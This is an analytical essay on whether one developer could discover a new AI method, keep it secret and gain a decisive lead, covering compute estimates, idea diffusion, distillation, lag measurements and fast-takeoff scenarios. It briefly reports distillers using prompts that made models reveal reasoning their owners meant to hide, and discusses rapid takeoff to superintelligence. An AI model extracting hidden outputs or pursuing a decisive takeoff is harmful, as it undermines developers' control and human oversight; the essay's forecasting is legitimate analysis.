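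An outsider with an unusual idea therefore still has a chance at this stage, but needs either money or a method that works well at small scale. Byrnes expects such a method.

### Byrnes's estimate from the brain

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes estimates that about one consumer graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed, and could even train it from scratch. By "human-level" he means able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He gives a 75 percent chance that a gaming PC from January 2023 with an Nvidia RTX 4090 card could run such a system. The estimate applies about three years after the method becomes widely known, so the earliest versions might need more computing power.

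His argument starts from the connections between brain cells, called synapses.

1. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, and each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 1 times a second. That makes 10^13 to 10^14 signals a second.
2. One arithmetic operation is probably enough to represent each signal, so the brain does the equivalent of at most 10^14 FLOP per second.
3. Software could run the brain's learning algorithm without imitating individual neurons. Byrnes guesses that this would reduce the requirement about a hundredfold.
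4. The RTX 4090 performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP per second, so it should be more than enough.

Byrnes illustrates the third step with attempts to make PCs imitate the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console. One programmer struggled to run a perfect imitation on a PC with a clock a thousand times faster than the console's, though less exact imitations had run the same games well on PCs of the 1990s. The example makes a large reduction in computing power plausible but does not show how large it would be for brains, and Byrnes admits that he gives no justification for the figure of 100.

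He estimates how much computation training would need, relative to running, by comparing a childhood with a working year. Raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of the engineer's work. For present AI, Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk, has suggested that the ratio of training to a year of running is several hundred million. If a new method learned as people do, hardware that could run it could also train it.

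A card that only matched the speed of a human brain would need 20 years to get through 20 years of learning. Training on one card is therefore practical only if something like the hundredfold saving is real, in which case it would take about three months. Byrnes expects researchers to use perhaps ten H100s, which is still a very small operation.

### Memory and other objections

A computer also has to store what the system knows. Byrnes compared the adult brain with language models and first estimated that it holds at most about 10 gigabytes of information. He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people such as Kim Peek, who is said to have memorised at least 9,000 books. That much information would not fit in the card's own 24 gigabytes of memory, but Byrnes stands by his conclusion.

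The gap becomes much larger if every synapse needs its own number. At one byte each, 10^14 synapses would need 100 terabytes, which is the memory of more than 1,000 H100s. Jacob Cannell, who has written his own forecasts of brain-like AI, also estimates that training would take about 1,000 graphics chips, because of memory rather than speed. Byrnes replies that many synapses probably store the same information. For instance, each small patch of the visual cortex has to learn separately how to detect edges, whereas software can learn it once and reuse it everywhere.

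If Cannell is right, a developer could not overtake the others from a basement, but a small team still might. Renting 1,000 H100s for a year would cost about $24 million at October's price, which is an ordinary sum for a well-funded start-up.

A comment on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* points out that graphics cards reach their advertised speed only on dense matrix multiplication, in which nearly every number takes part in the calculation. Brain activity is sparse, with most neurons silent at any moment, so a card might run a brain-like program far below its rated speed. Byrnes answers that a program need not have one simulated neuron for each real one. We can't settle this without knowing the algorithm. If the new method suits present chips badly, the large laboratories' huge stocks of hardware will also be less useful for running it.

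Other forecasters expect a much larger requirement. When Byrnes wrote, the median forecast from 108 people on Metaculus was that human-parity AI would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second five years after it was first demonstrated. That is 3,000 times his upper bound, even though their test was easier than his standard of doing science like von Neumann. He suspects they were imagining a larger version of present models, while he was assuming a new idea.

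### The cost of a lifetime's computation

Multiplying the brain's speed by the length of a childhood gives a rough estimate of training compute. *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's explanation of a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, describes estimating the brain's speed as daunting. Joe Carlsmith's report on the subject, which Byrnes used as his starting point, allowed for as many as 10^15 signals a second and 100 operations for each. One rough estimate of a human lifetime's computation is 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second for 20 years.

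| Assumed speed of the brain (FLOP per second) | FLOP in 20 years | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^12, Byrnes's bound after the hundredfold saving | 6 × 10^20 | $600 |
| 10^14, Byrnes's bound without it | 6 × 10^22 | $61,000 |
| 5 × 10^14, the rough lifetime estimate | 3 × 10^23 | $290,000 |
| 10^17, the top of Carlsmith's range | 6 × 10^25 | $61 million |

The costs use the October price of $2.74 an hour. At the median advertised price of $3.53, the lifetime estimate is about $370,000. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H100 rents had risen 35 percent since January, although people usually expect such costs to fall as chips age. Even the highest figure in the table is a small part of what GPT-6 Astra's training run is thought to have cost.

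A start-up would need more than a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of computing to build general AI. Training Chinchilla in 2022 took twice the lifetime estimate, and the model came nowhere near general human ability. The brain shows that some method can reach that ability with the estimated amount of computing, but nobody has that method. A team would also need many attempts before one worked. A hundred attempts at the lifetime estimate would cost $29 million, before salaries.

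Cotra thought AGI might be more likely to emerge from many interacting projects than from one brain-sized training run, much as the Industrial Revolution emerged from many technologies. If so, the computing power needed for a single run would be a poor predictor of who builds AGI first.

### Compute overhang

The laboratories have spent years building up hardware to train and run LLMs, and a new method could use this compute overhang immediately. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had compute equivalent to 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025 (likely range 1.25 to 2.19 million). Its compute had grown about 17-fold in two years, and OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 amount.

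If the chips counted in the end-of-2025 figure again achieve 40 percent of their rated speed, together they perform about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP per second. Suppose that, with the old method, one AI worker at human speed would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, the Metaculus forecasters' figure.

- With the old method, OpenAI could run about 4,600 workers.
- With a method 100 times as efficient, it could run about 460,000.

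Since the copies would not sleep, 460,000 of them would work as many hours as 1.9 million full-time employees. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy all of OpenAI's chips for about eight days. The new method would need 10^25 FLOP for the same result, so OpenAI could complete 12 such runs a day. If Byrnes's upper bound of 10^14 FLOP per second is right, the same chips could run about 14 million workers.

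The example makes two generous assumptions. The first is that OpenAI would use all its chips, which would require it to stop serving customers. Using only the half devoted to research would cut the number of copies to 230,000. The second is that the method is 100 times as efficient both to train and to run. Compute-equivalent gains usually measure training alone, and a system that learned from very little data might still need a lot of computing power to run.

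Sam Altman argued in 2023 that reaching AGI sooner might be safer, because a smaller compute overhang would make takeoff slower. Byrnes thinks this argument came too late, because by his estimate there was already enough hardware to run an enormous number of human-level systems. If the computing power required is closer to the Metaculus figure, the growth in hardware since 2023 matters a good deal. On the same assumptions, OpenAI's chips at the end of that year could have run only about 27,000 copies of the more efficient system.

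Much of the world's hardware is outside the AI laboratories. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, five American technology companies own over 70 percent of all AI compute, and most of them rent some of it out. A small team could therefore use part of the overhang, but only as much as it could pay for. One million dollars rents 500 H100s for a month, enough for about 130 copies of the hundredfold method. A sudden order for a million chips would be much harder to fill in a market where, as Asianet Newsable reports, the rental price of the H200, a newer chip, had risen 160 percent since January.

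### Who gains most from efficiency

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given ability. Training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that every developer gets more from the same budget, so the one with the largest budget reaches new abilities first. If an ability appears only above some level of performance, the largest developers may be the only ones to have it until efficiency improves further.

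Their basic model assumes that everyone shares the improvement. In the scenario considered here, only the developer that finds it has it, at least at first, so the improvement must be large enough to make up for any shortfall in that developer's compute. If it makes each unit of compute g times as effective, a developer with compute c matches a rival with compute C when g × c = C.

A team with 500 H100s competing with OpenAI's 1.74 million would need a gain, g, of about 3,500, roughly ten times the transformer's estimated gain over the LSTM at 2023 budgets. A start-up spending $500 million a year could rent about 21,000 H100s and would need a gain of about 84. A small team would therefore need either an idea with a much larger gain than any on record or a good deal of money.

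This calculation doesn't apply if the old method couldn't reach general AI at any budget. In that case, rivals couldn't make up for the missing idea with more chips, and the team would need only enough compute to get its own system working. Byrnes expects this, which is why his low estimate matters so much to his view.

A large lab would need a far smaller efficiency gain to take the lead. By Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025, Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1.58 million H100s, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceX's AI division 0.6 million. A threefold gain that only SpaceX had would have put it slightly ahead of OpenAI in effective compute. A hundredfold gain would equal a little over three years of growth at OpenAI's recent pace of about fourfold a year.

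A laboratory could also put the idea to use quickly. Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up. He argues that because they have now done so, any leading laboratory willing to bet on a new paradigm could soon give it enough compute to train models the size of a human brain. He seems right about the chips, but some engineering would remain. Several innovations in Barnett's list exist only to make training work across many chips, and a very different method might need its own versions.

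A laboratory could move just as quickly on a small team's idea, once it learned how the method worked.

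## Whether the finder could keep the method to itself

A lead that rests on an idea ends when rivals learn the idea or find it for themselves. The finder can try to hide how its method works, or that it has one at all. Hiding the method's existence is safer, but then the finder can't sell anything that would reveal it. Hanson noted on Overcoming Bias that a project that isolates itself this way gives up revenue that would help it grow.

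### Publication, staff and theft

Vaswani and his colleagues at Google published the transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it a year later. By the end of 2022 Google was hurrying to respond to ChatGPT, which was based on Google's own design. Publishing was normal at the time, and nobody could know how valuable the design would become, since much of its advantage appeared only at larger scale. A company that recognised its idea as the last piece of general AI would be very unlikely to publish it, but an academic team with a promising small experiment probably would, before anyone knew how important the idea was.

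Employees who know the method can leave and take it to a competitor. All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper eventually left Google, several of them to found companies. Kaplan and McCandlish, who had measured the scaling laws at OpenAI, helped found Anthropic. California, where most leading American laboratories are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. Trade-secret law can stop departing employees from taking documents, but they will still remember which approach worked.

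Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) adds gossip between researchers to the list, and notes that knowledge moves in both directions. Researchers leave the richest laboratories for poorer ones, but the richest can also hire almost anyone. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, after adjusting for the cost of living. A small team with a valuable idea has few people who could leak it, but it would struggle to match the pay that richer laboratories would offer them.

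Theft is harder to measure because successful thieves don't disclose it. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions a former Google engineer whom American prosecutors indicted in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. A new method might be easier to steal than a finished model, since a researcher could memorise the main idea.

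### What a released product reveals

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. It hid most of the model's written reasoning from users and kept the training recipe secret, but disclosed that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason in steps. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled o1, and published both the weights and a paper on how it had trained the model. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, a tenth of its very rough guess for o1.

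OpenAI had this method to itself for a little over four months after the release. It got its first convincing results in mid-2023, so for more than a year before the release outsiders had at most rumours. A developer can evidently protect an important idea for about a year if it sells nothing that depends on the idea. But OpenAI needed much of that time to turn the first results into a usable model, and it did not emerge far ahead of everyone else.

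DeepSeek was also closer to a reasoning model when o1 appeared than the four-month gap suggests. Seven months earlier, in February 2024, it had published GRPO, the RL algorithm it used for R1. It might have built one without OpenAI's example, though later than it did.

Reasoning training sped up progress, but most of the leading developers shared in the gains. Epoch AI finds that the best models have since gained 14 points a year on its capabilities index, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on the index on March 31, 2025, and OpenAI regained it 16 days later with o3.

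First place was no more secure in autumn 2026. On October 28 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, available only to selected users, rose to the top of the testing firm Artificial Analysis's ranking. Three weeks later Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the first two places, and Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, was third. If any of the three companies had a decisive method at that point, it wasn't evident from its public models.

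Something similar happened with AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. According to Epoch AI, a small group of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months, with little public information to work from.

### How long until someone else finds it

Suppose the finder leaks nothing, and n rivals are looking for the same idea. Each finds it at a rate of r a year, so that a rival searching alone would need 1/r years on average. If the rivals search independently, their rates add up to nr. The chance that none of them has found the idea after t years is

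P(no rival yet) = e^(−nrt)

and the average wait for the first of them is 1/(nr). With five rivals and a rate of 0.1 a year, each would need ten years alone, but the average wait for the first is 1/(5 × 0.1), or two years.

A known success raises r. Rivals move people and chips to a problem once they know it has a solution. They can study the product's price, speed and mistakes for hints, and rule out methods that would not produce them. They also persist longer. A researcher will usually drop a new architecture after a disappointing small test, but might run a larger test after hearing that a new architecture has worked for someone else. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect. Roger Bannister first ran a mile in under four minutes in May 1954, and John Landy did it within seven weeks.

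A rival that has the idea still has to train a model with it. Epoch AI uses an illustrative training time of three months, and adding that to the wait gives the following leads over five rivals.

| Rate for each rival | Average wait for the idea | Average lead | Chance of a lead over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 a year | 24 months | 27 months | 88% |
| 0.3 a year | 8 months | 11 months | 69% |
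| 1 a year | 2.4 months | 5.4 months | 29% |

The first row might describe an idea whose existence the finder has kept secret, and the last row might describe an idea behind a product that everyone can buy. The rates are invented, but the table correctly shows the effect of multiplying r by ten.

Discoveries tend to become possible once their ingredients are available, so several people come across them at nearly the same time. When one developer finds the idea, its rivals may therefore be close to finding it too, even if they hear nothing about it. The same formula may overestimate how long they would need, since it implies roughly nine years if the whole field finds an idea as important as the transformer only about once in that time.

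Nobody knows r in advance, which makes very long leads more likely than the average rate would suggest. Suppose the rate for each of five rivals is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18 a year. The average is still 0.1, but the expected wait rises from 2 years to about 5.6, the average of 10 and 1.1. The long wait comes from the case in which every rival considers the idea unpromising. Their searches are then not independent, because they share a mistake. If Byrnes is right that most of the field is working on the wrong kind of algorithm, we are in that case, at least until the finder shows what its system can do.

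### The atomic bomb and public-key cryptography

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Soviet scientists had details of the plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist inside the American project. They also knew from the destruction of Hiroshima that such weapons worked, and a few days later the American government published a general account of the science and the factories behind them. The first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of the American one, but it still took four years, largely because the Soviet Union had to find uranium and build reactors to turn it into plutonium.

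According to Overcoming Bias, Bostrom expected the delay between AI projects to resemble the years or decades between different countries' first nuclear weapons and rockets. That seems too long for a rival laboratory with a million chips and a working training system, since it could probably run a new method on the chips it already owns. The comparison is more reasonable for a developer that can't get chips, or for a method that needs hardware nobody has built yet.

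Public-key cryptography is a closer match for a pure idea. It lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key, because each person publishes one key for locking messages and keeps another for unlocking them. James Ellis, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, but GCHQ kept the work secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in the United States, and in 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same method as Cocks. GCHQ did not reveal that it had got there first until 1997.

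GCHQ's secret never leaked, but outsiders rediscovered the general idea after about six years and the practical method after about three and a half. They had no hint that a solution existed, and very few people outside government worked on cryptography. AI has far more researchers, so rediscovery should take less time unless hardly any of them would consider the idea. GCHQ also gained very little from its years of exclusive knowledge because it made little use of what it had found.

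### How far behind the followers are

Researchers have most carefully measured the lag behind the leaders for Chinese developers and open-weight models, which anyone can download. The two groups overlap, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of lag. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, and it is always partly a forecast.

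To compare models that have taken different tests, evaluators borrow a method from school examinations. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), gives each model i an ability θ_i and each task j a difficulty δ_j. The chance that the model solves the task is

p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − δ_j)))

CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, converts the abilities to points, and draws a trend through the best American models. It measures a Chinese model's lag from the date when the trend passed that model's score.

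In April 2026, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the time a task that DeepSeek's model solved half the time. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's model lagged by about eight months, compared with about two months based on the tests DeepSeek had chosen.

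Part of the difference comes from private tests, which developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Followers seem to do best on the abilities that public tests measure.

Epoch AI's capabilities index also combines many tests on one scale. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. For open-weight models in the first months of 2026, Epoch AI (2026) found an average lag of four months, or 8 points. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out on April 20, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier.

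A gap of 8 points takes about seven months to close at 14 points a year, so the forward-looking lag is longer than the backward-looking one. scaling01 estimates a backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July. But the article's trend lines suggest that Chinese models won't match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, until March 2027.

Later measurements mostly cover specific skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate for cyber abilities, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer estimates for cyber abilities and for visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

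| Date | Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | about 8 months | CAISI |
| May 2026 | open and closed models | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 and US models | 4.4–5.3 months | scaling01 |
| August 2026 | open and closed models, cyber | 4–7 months | Semafor |
| September 2026 | open and closed models, furniture assembly | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
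| October 2026 | open and closed models, cyber | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

CAISI's assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, is consistent with the same range. In July, CAISI judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December.

A lag of four to eight months is short for developers with so much less compute. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. A rival as rich as the finder should need less time to copy the same idea. But the smaller developers were following a known approach that they could copy in many ways, and their lag may not apply to a secret method of a new kind.

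### What distillation can copy

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to predict them. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used those to improve one of Alibaba's models.

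The student can come close to its teacher if it is large enough. In the results Epoch AI gives for distilling R1, R1 scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition, a student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage without removing it.

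Dwarkesh Patel thinks distillation explains why followers stay so close. He argues that if developers made progress mainly through architectural refinements and training tricks, catching up would be hard, because nobody can infer these from a model's answers. Followers catch up within months, so he concludes that progress must come mainly from better data, which anyone with access to a model can collect from it.

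His experiment with Han supports this for small pretraining runs. But the argument assumes that training tricks have no other way to spread. They spread all the time through staff and published papers, and DeepSeek published much of its own work. Reasoning training was a change of method, and rivals had it within months. A short lag therefore shows that whatever drives progress is spreading, but not that it must be data.

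Patel's distinction still matters here. Suppose a developer finds an algorithm that can learn a new profession from a few weeks of practice. A rival could buy a million of its answers about tax law and train an LLM to give similar ones. The LLM would then match the original system's knowledge of tax law on that date, but would not gain its ability to learn the next profession so quickly. The rival would have to collect answers again for every new skill, and would always be copying what the original system had already learned. That might be good enough to compete commercially in common work, but it would help much less in research, where the useful answers don't exist yet.

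So a missing insight of the kind Byrnes expects would be harder to copy through distillation than most recent progress has been, but no better protected against departing employees or independent discovery. A small team would have few people who knew the method, but it would need money, so it might give up its exclusive hold by selling to a large laboratory before rivals got the method in any of these ways.

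### How much distillation explains

On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that the companies had spread requests over fraudulent accounts and resellers, switched automatically to another route when one closed, and used prompts that made models output reasoning their owners meant to hide. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but did not accuse it of directing them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

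CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies' strongest claim, that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. The agencies conceded that distillation itself is common in the industry. Reuters later reported that an American official called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

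There is little doubt about the volume of copying. Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open model Olmo, examined Anthropic's earlier accusations in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Anthropic had counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made over 13 million of these and DeepSeek only about 150,000, which Lambert considered negligible. He estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot together might have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. That would be enough to make a real difference, since Olmo 3 used 20 billion for the corresponding stage of training.

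We can't judge how much the copied data helped from its volume alone, because RL has become a larger part of training, and in RL a developer can't replace the model's own attempts with another model's. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert says that copied answers mainly get a model started in a new subject, before a long period of further training. He thinks this makes distillation less important than it was. He also doubts the allegation that Moonshot used Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, because Fable 5 came out only 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3.

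Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, goes further and expects that losing access to American models would not greatly slow Chinese developers. They could hire Chinese experts to write examples, as American laboratories already do with their own experts. The R1 paper also describes a version that learned to reason by RL alone, without examples from a stronger model. That version worked, though less smoothly. This is good evidence that DeepSeek understood the method, whatever it may also have copied for the version it released.

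The agencies can see traffic that outsiders can't, so their account of what the companies did deserves more weight than their judgment of how much it helped. Lambert and Beren have the better argument on the second question, because they explain which stages of training copied answers can and can't replace. The agencies suggested that American companies secretly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. If this blocked distillation and the gap was wider a year or so later, that would suggest the agencies were right about how much copying helped.

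### Why leads could lengthen

Developers already publish less than they did when Google released the transformer. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University's commentary on the 2026 AI Index. If a developer doesn't publish a method, academics can hardly build on it, and rivals have to rely more on hiring people who know it.

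Companies also keep some of their best models internal for a time. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced it. Outsiders can't distil a model until they have access to it. Measured lags between public models leave out this internal period, so they understate how far behind a follower is if it releases its best model at once. The article attributes much of Kimi K3's apparent success in July to American laboratories holding back stronger models while unsure of the legal position.

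A large laboratory can now sell its older models while keeping its newest one private for research, so Hanson's point about the revenue lost through secrecy applies less to it than to a small team. According to Interconnects, leading laboratories use internal models to produce training data for the ones they sell. In April 2026 Epoch AI described the benefit of using AI in AI research as perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected it to grow over the next few years. A developer whose private model made its researchers much faster would gain from secrecy even if the model earned nothing directly.

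Compute may also widen the gap. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips each, while export controls limit what Chinese developers can buy. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, as saying that the gap between Chinese and American AI may be growing.

The measured lags don't yet show a clear increase. Epoch AI estimated the average lag of open models at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. That change is too small to mean much, and the longer lags it found that autumn concern particular skills. There is even less sign that one American laboratory is pulling ahead of the others. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can all publish less, keep their best models private and use them for research. If all three do, their joint lead over everyone else could grow by many months without any of them getting much further ahead of the other two.

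## How fast a new method could go from weak to superhuman

Rival developers have usually caught up within months, so six months is a reasonable lead to test. To leave every rival clearly behind, the developer that finds the insight has to finish takeoff before its closest rival starts.

### A six-month lead under slow and fast growth

Suppose we measure ability with a single number, and a new method starts at 1 and becomes superintelligent at 1,000, about ten doublings later. The developer that finds the method starts six months before its rival, and both improve at the same rate. In the slow case, ability doubles every six months, and in the fast case, every two weeks.

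| Time since the finder started | Finder, slow | Rival, slow | Finder, fast | Rival, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 | not started | 90 | not started |
| 20 weeks | 1.7 | not started | 1,000 | not started |
| 6 months | 2 | 1 | over 1,000 | 1 |
| 12 months | 4 | 2 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| 5 years | 1,000 | 500 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |

If two developers' systems improve along the same exponential curve, the leader's is 2^(L/d) times as capable as the other's, where L is the lead and d is the doubling time. For example, the developer that finds the insight might have a 26-week lead. If growth is slow and going from weak to superhuman takes five years, its system is never more than twice as capable as its rival's. If growth is fast and this takes only 20 weeks, its system becomes superhuman six weeks before the rival starts.

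A shorter lead could still matter a lot. If the finder were only two months ahead in the fast case, the rival would be at about 50 when the finder reached 1,000. But the finder would have just two months to use its advantage.

### Bostrom's relation

Bostrom calls the effort that goes into improving a system its optimization power, and the difficulty of improving it further its recalcitrance. *Superintelligence 6* gives his relation between them:

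rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

This relationship is true by definition, so it can't be used to predict growth without assumptions about how optimization power and recalcitrance change. If both stay constant, intelligence rises by the same amount every year. If the system does its own research, optimization power grows with its intelligence. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance stays constant, and faster than exponential if recalcitrance falls. If recalcitrance rises as fast as intelligence, then intelligence again rises by the same amount every year.

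Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. A developer with a six-month lead would finish a fast takeoff before its rivals started one, might finish a moderate one, and would not come close to finishing a slow one.

Bostrom expected optimization power to rise, first because human-level AI would attract money and people, and later because the system would reach what he calls the crossover, the point after which its own work drives most of its further improvement. The reading guide gives an example of how far an ordinary company is from that point. If Google made its search 10 percent faster, and its staff spent 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, Google would save 0.05 percent of its work time and make its next improvement 1.0005 times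 as fast.

More effort doesn't always bring faster progress, either. Public funding for renewable energy research rose steeply around 1980, after the oil crisis, but according to the guide, there was surprisingly little relation between funding and how fast the technologies improved.

In Bostrom's most extreme case, the last key insight arrives late, and the first system to use it may already be beyond human level, so AI passes the human range in a single step. A commenter on the guide defends a version of this, arguing that an AI becomes superhuman overall once its thinking matches a person's, if it was already faster and knew more than people and fell short only because its thinking was worse. LLMs now fit that description fairly well. This makes the single step more plausible than when Bostrom wrote, for a laboratory that could add the missing ability to an existing model.

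Under this relation, takeoff could be fast because the new method is easy to improve, or because AI does so much of the research that even a method that is hard to improve gets better quickly.

### A method that is easy to improve

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes guesses that once a new kind of AI first does something impressive, reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on LLMs, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes expects the new AI to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligent in at most two years, and a single training run might even be enough.

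Byrnes expects a fast rise partly because he argues, based on the brain's cortex, that intelligence has a fairly simple core, and partly because of how he thinks the new method would learn. LLMs quickly become useful by imitating human text, but he expects imitation to stop producing gains near the limit of what people already know. A system that doesn't imitate has to learn from scratch. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, which needed a lot of training to play as well as a skilled person and little more to play far better. On this view, most of the work comes before the system looks impressive, and the same process that brings it to human level will take it further.

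Developers could also easily improve a human-level system by enlarging it, speeding it up, making it more curious, or copying it and merging what the copies had learned. If they got stuck, they could consult some 100,000 papers on how the brain works, which would be much more useful once somebody understood the outline. Byrnes expects one training run, from random numbers to adult ability, to take a couple of weeks, which is about 500 times as fast as a 20-year human childhood.

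The resulting system would have gaps in its knowledge but could fill them quickly. Byrnes imagines asking it about cryptocurrency when its training had never covered the subject. After a day of reading and trying out code, which at its speed would amount to months or years of thinking, it would understand the subject better than any human expert.

Thirty person-years of work would take five people six years, and 15 people the full two years that Byrnes allows. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers has that much staff time every 11 days, although nobody could divide the work so finely. Low recalcitrance would help a rival just as much once it learned the idea, so Byrnes's scenario depends on rivals not noticing. He thinks they wouldn't notice, because the developers would have little reason to release an early version. The developers would not need the revenue to pay for compute, and their engineers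 could improve the system instead of preparing it for customers.

### Whether weaker versions would come first

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI would already transform the economy. He therefore expects world output to complete a four-year doubling before it begins its first one-year doubling. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, which everyone would notice.

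Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's account of the debate. But if he is right about the weaker versions, they would give rivals an early warning and a strong reason to start work on the method themselves.

His argument also applies to the advantages on Byrnes's list. Developers can add size, speed and copies before a system reaches human level, to make up for what it lacks. Byrnes replies that something must then be holding progress back. Developers might have used up any single ingredient early, but not all of them. He thinks a gradualist has to name a bottleneck that lets the method do impressive things but still keeps it from superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one.

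In the comments, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests that the first working version might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, and that making it as efficient as the brain would take time. He expects that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a much larger cluster to train a system that can automate big parts of AI research.

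Greenblatt also questions the comparison with AlphaZero. Chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range, and they did quite well along the way with the help of human examples. In one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player at hour 15 to somewhat above the best at hour 40. From this and other evidence, Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times more compute. He puts that rise at 5.5 standard deviations of skill among human players. For general AI, he expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the same rise would take 4.6 tenfold increases, or roughly 38,000 times more compute.

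Whether this slows the finder depends on how much compute the first good version uses.

| First good version trained on | Needs 300 times more | Needs 38,000 times more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 H100s | 3,000 H100s, or about $2.8 million for two weeks at October's price | 380,000 H100s, which only the largest developers have |
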